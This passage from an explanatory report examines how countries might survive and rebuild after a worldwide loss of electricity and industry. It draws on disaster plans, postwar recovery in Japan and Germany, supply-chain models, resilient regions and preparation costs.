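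The plan dates from 2016. Matthews describes CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft that the agency published for public comment. At level three and above, a coordination group would normally bring together the agencies involved. The FBI would pursue the attackers, CISA would help the owners of damaged systems, and intelligence officials would share what they knew about the threat. Private companies would largely run their own recovery.

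This plan would do little to help feed a city. CISA states that the plan applies only to the cyber part of an incident and leaves physical damage and threats to public health to other emergency plans. CISA calls it a flexible framework, not step-by-step instructions. The plan lists web pages, email addresses and phone numbers for reporting an attack, most of which would soon be useless in a wide blackout. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 10 November 2026) reports that the agency had also given its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond.

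Other American plans cover food, water and shelter, including one for long power outages that the Federal Emergency Management Agency published in 2017. A year later, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advised the president, concluded that the country was not ready for a widespread outage lasting weeks or months. It recommended that households prepare for two weeks instead of three days, and that communities set up places where fuel, water, medical care and communications would remain available.

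European governments mostly plan for shorter periods. The European Union asks households to be able to manage for three days, Sweden asks for a week, and Germany advises keeping up to ten days of food and water. Leaked British documents from 2022 described preparations for a national power cut of up to seven days, with food, water and shelter going first to the young, the old and carers. Finland, however, keeps at least six months of grain for its people and several months of imported fuel, so its officials would still have food and fuel to ration after the first few weeks.

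## How industry could be rebuilt, and how long it would take

Even Finland's reserves would run out unless refineries and fertiliser factories restarted, and those need electricity. A badly damaged grid can't supply it without new transformers, and the factories that make transformers, and the copper, insulating paper, oil and core steel that go into them, need power too. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how a blackout could prolong itself. Without power, oil and gas production stops, and then so does the transport needed to deliver parts for repairing the grid.

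There are ways into this circle. The first power stations went up before any grid existed, with steam engines and coal. Today hydroelectric dams supply about a seventh of the world's electricity and need no fuel. Making a transformer also takes little electricity compared with what a dam produces. Even at a generous 10 megawatt-hours per ton of material, a 100-megawatt dam could supply enough for a 400-ton transformer in:

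400 × 10 ÷ 100 = 40 hours

A country with working dams would have enough power to make transformers. Getting the materials to the factory would be harder, because few plants make some of them. For example, only one American company makes the steel for transformer cores.

### An order for restarting industry

Engineers could break the circle in roughly this order:

1. Dams supply small power islands, where waterworks, mills, fuel depots and repair workshops get electricity first.
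2. Crews salvage equipment. When demand is a tenth of normal, many transformers have little to do, so crews can move any that fit elsewhere. Workshops can rewind some burnt-out ones with copper from unused cables and keep the old steel core.
3. Coal mines, gas fields, oil wells and refineries get power, so that other power stations can run and lorries have fuel.
4. Fertiliser factories restart, in time for the next sowing if possible.
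5. Steelworks, copper refineries and transformer factories follow, along with workshops that make spare parts for all of them.
6. Electronics factories come last. Making computer chips takes very pure materials and specialised machines from many countries, so people might have to reuse old chips for years.

Fertiliser comes before steel because a missed sowing costs a year's harvest. Most fertiliser factories need natural gas, but Norway used hydropower from the late 1920s to make ammonia with hydrogen from water. This takes about 12 megawatt-hours per tonne of nitrogen. At today's average of 70 kilograms per hectare, a 100-megawatt dam running all year could fertilise:

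100 × 8,760 ÷ 12 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1 million hectares

Few factories now have the equipment for this, so restoring the gas supply would usually be quicker.

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into precise shapes. A skilled machinist can use a lathe to make many of the parts for another lathe, so a few surviving workshops could equip others. Many modern machine tools depend on computer controls that an attack might disable, which would make old manual ones valuable.

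Most factories would be undamaged after a software loss, so countries could take several of these steps at once. After widespread physical damage, they would depend much more on salvage until transformer factories could restart.

### How a small loss of industry can spread

A country could repair most of its factories and still produce far less than before, because factories depend on each other's products. An early version of *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3% of the world's industry and cut global industrial output by 25%.

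They estimated the direct damage by comparing the area that each weapon would destroy with a map of industrial sites. To estimate the effect on supply chains, they fitted a power law to past disruptions:

D = a × Lᵇ

Here L is the share of industry destroyed, D is the fall in output, and a and b come from the data. If b is less than one, the first losses reduce output the most. A curve through the earlier estimate (3% of industry destroyed, a 25% fall in output) and a commonly cited figure for wartime Japan (30% destroyed, an 80% fall) would have a b of about 0.5. Destroying four times as much industry would then only double the fall in output.

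The revised version uses seven disruptions. It assumes that Russia strikes the United States with 2,030 warheads and that Russia suffers proportionally similar damage. Blouin and colleagues now estimate that industrial output would fall by about 58% in each country and by at least 20% worldwide. The two countries produce just under a fifth of the world's industrial output, so their losses would account for about 11 percentage points of the global decline. Most of the rest would come from lost trade.

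The seven cases range from major hurricanes to the Second World War, according to *End time economics* (Jehn, 2026). Seven events this different are a weak basis for a general law. The model is also little help in understanding the start of a worldwide blackout, when most factories would stop anyway, but it is more useful for thinking about the recovery. If the relationship held in reverse, a world that had restarted 97% of its industry might still be missing a quarter of its output, because the other 3% made parts that the rest needed.

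### Why Japanese factories stopped in 1945

Jehn and colleagues, citing the paper on nuclear war, also write in their review that the destruction of about 30% of Japan's industrial capacity caused production to fall by around 80%.

Japan lost 34% of its industrial machinery in the Second World War, according to official figures reproduced in the Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal and Monetary Policies in the Environment of Postwar Inflation*. Output in 1945 and 1946 fell to 20% of its wartime peak, according to Ohno's *Postwar Recovery, 1945-49* (2024). Weapons production had raised that peak, but output was also 70% below its mid-1930s level.

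A bigger problem with the Japanese evidence is that output might have collapsed even if no bomb had hit a factory. Ohno attributes the collapse to a lack of energy and materials, without which the surviving two-thirds of the machines could not run. Japan had lost only 11% of its electricity and gas equipment, but it had lost about 80% of its ships, and the Allied blockade had cut it off from its suppliers. Its experience is therefore better evidence for the effects of a software loss, which could leave factories intact but without fuel or materials, than for the effects of destruction alone, for which it is poor evidence.

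### How Japan and Germany recovered

Japan faced a similar circular dependence, since its coal mines needed steel for repairs and its steelworks needed fuel. In 1946 the economist Hiromi Arisawa proposed importing heavy oil to make steel, using the steel to repair the mines, and sending the extra coal to other industries. The American occupation authorities agreed to the imports after the Japanese government promised to produce 30 million tonnes of coal.

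Arisawa questioned the directors and chief engineers of all the coal mines to work out what each could produce. The government gave miners special housing and the mines cheap loans, and cities displayed the daily coal output in the streets. Production reached 29.3 million tonnes in 1947, although the imported oil arrived late. But the government printed money to pay for subsidies and loans, which contributed to triple-digit inflation until 1949, and people had to buy food on the black market because rations were too small.

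Japan's production in September 1947 was still about 45% of its 1930–34 level, according to an occupation report quoted in History Skills' *Historical sources on the Japanese economic miracle after WWII*. *Japan's Postwar Economy* reports that national income roughly regained its pre-war level by 1950 and was 50% above it by 1956. Because the population had grown, income per person in 1950 was still about a fifth lower than before the war.

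Outside aid paid for much of this. The United States gave Japan about $1.9 billion, over half of it in food. The trade figures from Japan's Ministry of Finance show how much the country relied on it:

| Period | Imports (million dollars) | Share paid for by US aid |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 to December 1946 | 305 | 63% |
| 1947 | 524 | 77% |
| 1948 | 683 | 67% |
| 1949 | 905 | 59% |
| 1950 | 974 | 37% |
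| 1951 | 2,217 | 8% |

When the main aid programme ended in 1951, American spending on the Korean War more than made up for it.

West Germany recovered at a similar pace. Its industrial output was about a third of the 1936 level in 1946 and about half by mid-1948, and it passed that level in 1950. Despite the bombing, West Germany had more industrial equipment in 1945 than in 1936 because it had built so many factories during the war. It also received roughly $3 billion in American aid.

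After a worldwide loss, no country could do what the United States did in these recoveries until a large one had restarted its own industry. Japan's growth rates can still give a rough idea of how long rebuilding would take. Mining and manufacturing grew by 22% a year in the decade after the war and by about 9% a year before it. The table applies both rates to different starting points.

| Industrial output when recovery begins | Years to full output at 22% a year | Years to full output at 9% a year |
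|---|---|---|
| 30% of normal | 6 | 14 |
| 10% of normal | 12 | 27 |
| 3% of normal | 18 | 41 |

Undamaged factories could restart much faster than this once they had power and materials. The slower rate is more plausible where people have to replace transformers and machinery without help. Food production would also affect the pace, because people who are ploughing with oxen or harvesting by hand can't work in a steelworks. A country would therefore gain a lot from restoring diesel and fertiliser supplies early, even if that delayed other industries.

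### Whether survivors could rebuild after a collapse

These estimates assume that most people survive and governments keep working. Researchers who study the long-term future also ask what would happen if neither were true. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), argue that survivors would probably rebuild even after a very deadly catastrophe. Luisa Rodriguez's 2020 essay is also optimistic, though it deals mainly with whether the survivors would die out. Haydn Belfield and Luke Kemp, who have both studied societal collapse at Cambridge, are doubtful. Kemp has compared civilisation to a badly built ladder whose steps fall away as people climb, so a fall from higher up is more dangerous.

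Ord points out that people in different parts of the world founded civilisations independently at least seven times. This is good evidence that survivors could return to farming and cities. It is weaker evidence that they could rebuild industry, which began only once, in Britain, and spread from there. But later countries industrialised much faster because they could copy what worked, and survivors would also have examples around them to copy.

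Optimists also expect crops and materials to survive. Modern crops yield far more than the wild plants the first farmers started with, although seed saved from hybrids does not breed true. The world's buildings, vehicles and machines contain about four tonnes of steel per person, and reshaping old steel is easier than making iron from ore. In some ways, metal would therefore be easier to obtain than it was in 1700.

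Fuel is a more serious concern, because people have already mined much of the coal that was easiest to reach. However, Britain mined only about two or three billion tonnes between 1700 and 1850, roughly what the world now mines in three or four months. The Powder River Basin in the western United States has several times as much within reach of surface mines. Most countries have nothing like this basin, and survivors without big excavators would have to start with seams that miners had already exposed. Dams and charcoal could replace some of the coal. A lack of coal could slow recovery and confine it to fewer places, but probably wouldn't prevent it.

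Books would preserve much of what people know, but practical skills are easier to lose. In the 2000s the United States struggled for years to make Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear weapons, because it had kept poor records and most of the people who had made it were gone. It succeeded in the end, with a large budget and working industry. How much a society forgets depends on how many people have each skill. Suppose 90% of the population dies and each specialist has the same chance of survival as everyone else. If only ten people have a skill, the chance that all of them die is:

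0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

With a hundred specialists, the chance that none survive falls to about one in 40,000. Common trades like welding would survive almost anywhere, while the most specialised parts of chipmaking might not. The risk would be greater if specialists lived in the cities with the highest death rates.

Lasting conflict could do more damage than any shortage of materials. A dam or refinery must run for years before its benefits outweigh the work of building it, so people are unlikely to build one if they expect a rival group to seize it. Somalia had no effective national government for about two decades after 1991. Private companies built mobile phone networks there, but they imported the equipment, and the country gained little heavy industry. Somalia's experience suggests that trade can recover during a long conflict but industry is much harder to rebuild. Past wars have ended, though,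 and conflict would have to continue almost everywhere for many generations to prevent recovery permanently.

The doubters also worry that a rebuilt society might have worse institutions. Jehn and colleagues note that societies tend to become more authoritarian during and after crises. Japan became more democratic after 1945, but under foreign occupation. In Germany, the form of government seems to have affected the recovery itself. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes research finding that bombed cities in Japan returned to their earlier population trends within about two decades. West German cities followed a similar pattern, but East German ones did not, possibly because central planning held back housing. East Germany still rebuilt its industry, so bad institutions seem more likely to make a recovery unpleasant than to prevent it.

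Denkenberger and colleagues think a loss of industry is unlikely to cause human extinction directly. They worry more about a slow recovery, during which a supervolcanic eruption or asteroid impact could occur while people had few means of coping with it. They add that the future climate might be less stable than it has been in the 10,000 years since farming began. Such eruptions and impacts are rare, however, so they would matter much less if recovery took decades than if it took thousands of years.

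### Which regions could restart the others

Recovery would be faster if some countries kept enough industry to help the rest. Jehn and colleagues name Australia and New Zealand as the best places to survive a loss of infrastructure, provided they can keep trading and cooperating. Both are remote, democratic food exporters. New Zealand makes some of its own nitrogen fertiliser, and the phosphorus in its soils could last for years or decades. Australia also has a good industrial base, though its alliance with the United States might make it a target in a nuclear war.

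Switzerland and Uruguay are also on the list. Both have low inequality and a lot of hydropower, whose heavy spinning turbines help keep a grid stable. The reviewers inferred that the two countries would be resilient to this kind of loss from what they already knew about them. No document in the review describes either country that way, and the reviewers say that other countries probably fit equally well.

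The review compares countries by counting how often documents named each one and adding the reviewers' own inferences. The totals don't rank countries by how fast they would recover, and a country can score well just because researchers have studied it often. Much of the work on Australia and New Zealand comes from a small group that includes Matt Boyd, one of the reviewers.

A country that copes well might still be unable to restart industry elsewhere. New Zealand and Uruguay have little heavy industry, and Australia imports most of its refined fuel. Australia could send grain, coal and iron ore, which would help countries with intact factories, but it makes too little steel to supply the world with machinery.

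Brazil may be better placed to restart industry. It gets more than half of its electricity from hydropower, produces oil and iron ore, and has factories that make both transformers and the steel for their cores. China has the world's largest hydropower capacity and makes more than half of its steel. Jehn and colleagues say that both countries meet many of their criteria, but not the one for stable democracy. Norway has oil and abundant hydropower and could help its neighbours, but it is more exposed to solar storms. Any of these countries could become the main supplier after a disaster if its grid came back early and its government was willing to export scarce equipment.

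The review recommends that resilient countries store food and seeds, keep the industries that a recovery would need, and prepare to coordinate an international response. Agreements about who would receive the first transformers or fertiliser would be easier to reach before a disaster than during one.

### What preparation would cost

Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that protecting electrical grids against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost about $20 billion in the US, or roughly $60 per American, and about $100 billion worldwide, or roughly $12 per person. Protection against cyberattacks would cost more. The money would go mainly towards preventing damage, so a country would still need a plan in case the protection failed.

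Cheaper measures to prepare people to live through the loss include a network of shortwave radios, plans for farming and transport without industry, and practical tests of foods and methods that are still mostly theoretical. Denkenberger and colleagues consider spending about $30 million on these measures, or 0.03% of the cost of protecting the world's grids. For comparison, they report that repairs and improvements at one Californian substation cost about $100 million after gunmen damaged 17 transformers there in 2013. They reject storing several years of food because it would cost far more, take years and worsen hunger in the meantime.

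To estimate the long-run benefit of these plans, they ran a model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and compared the plans with research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task a person can). One version of the model relied partly on a poll at a conference of effective altruists, people who try to find the most useful ways of doing good. It gave about 88% confidence that even the last dollar of the $30 million would do more for the long-term future than a dollar spent on AI safety. A version that used one researcher's estimates gave about 50%. Both versions gave about 99% for the first dollars spent.

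These percentages measure confidence in a ranking, not how much the plans would improve the chance of recovery. They depend on opinions about events that have never happened, and the researchers accept that errors in the model or the theory behind it would probably lower them. The comparison with AI is out of date because both AI and spending on its safety have changed greatly since 2021. Denkenberger and two of his co-authors also had an interest in the result, because they have worked with ALLFED, which develops such plans.
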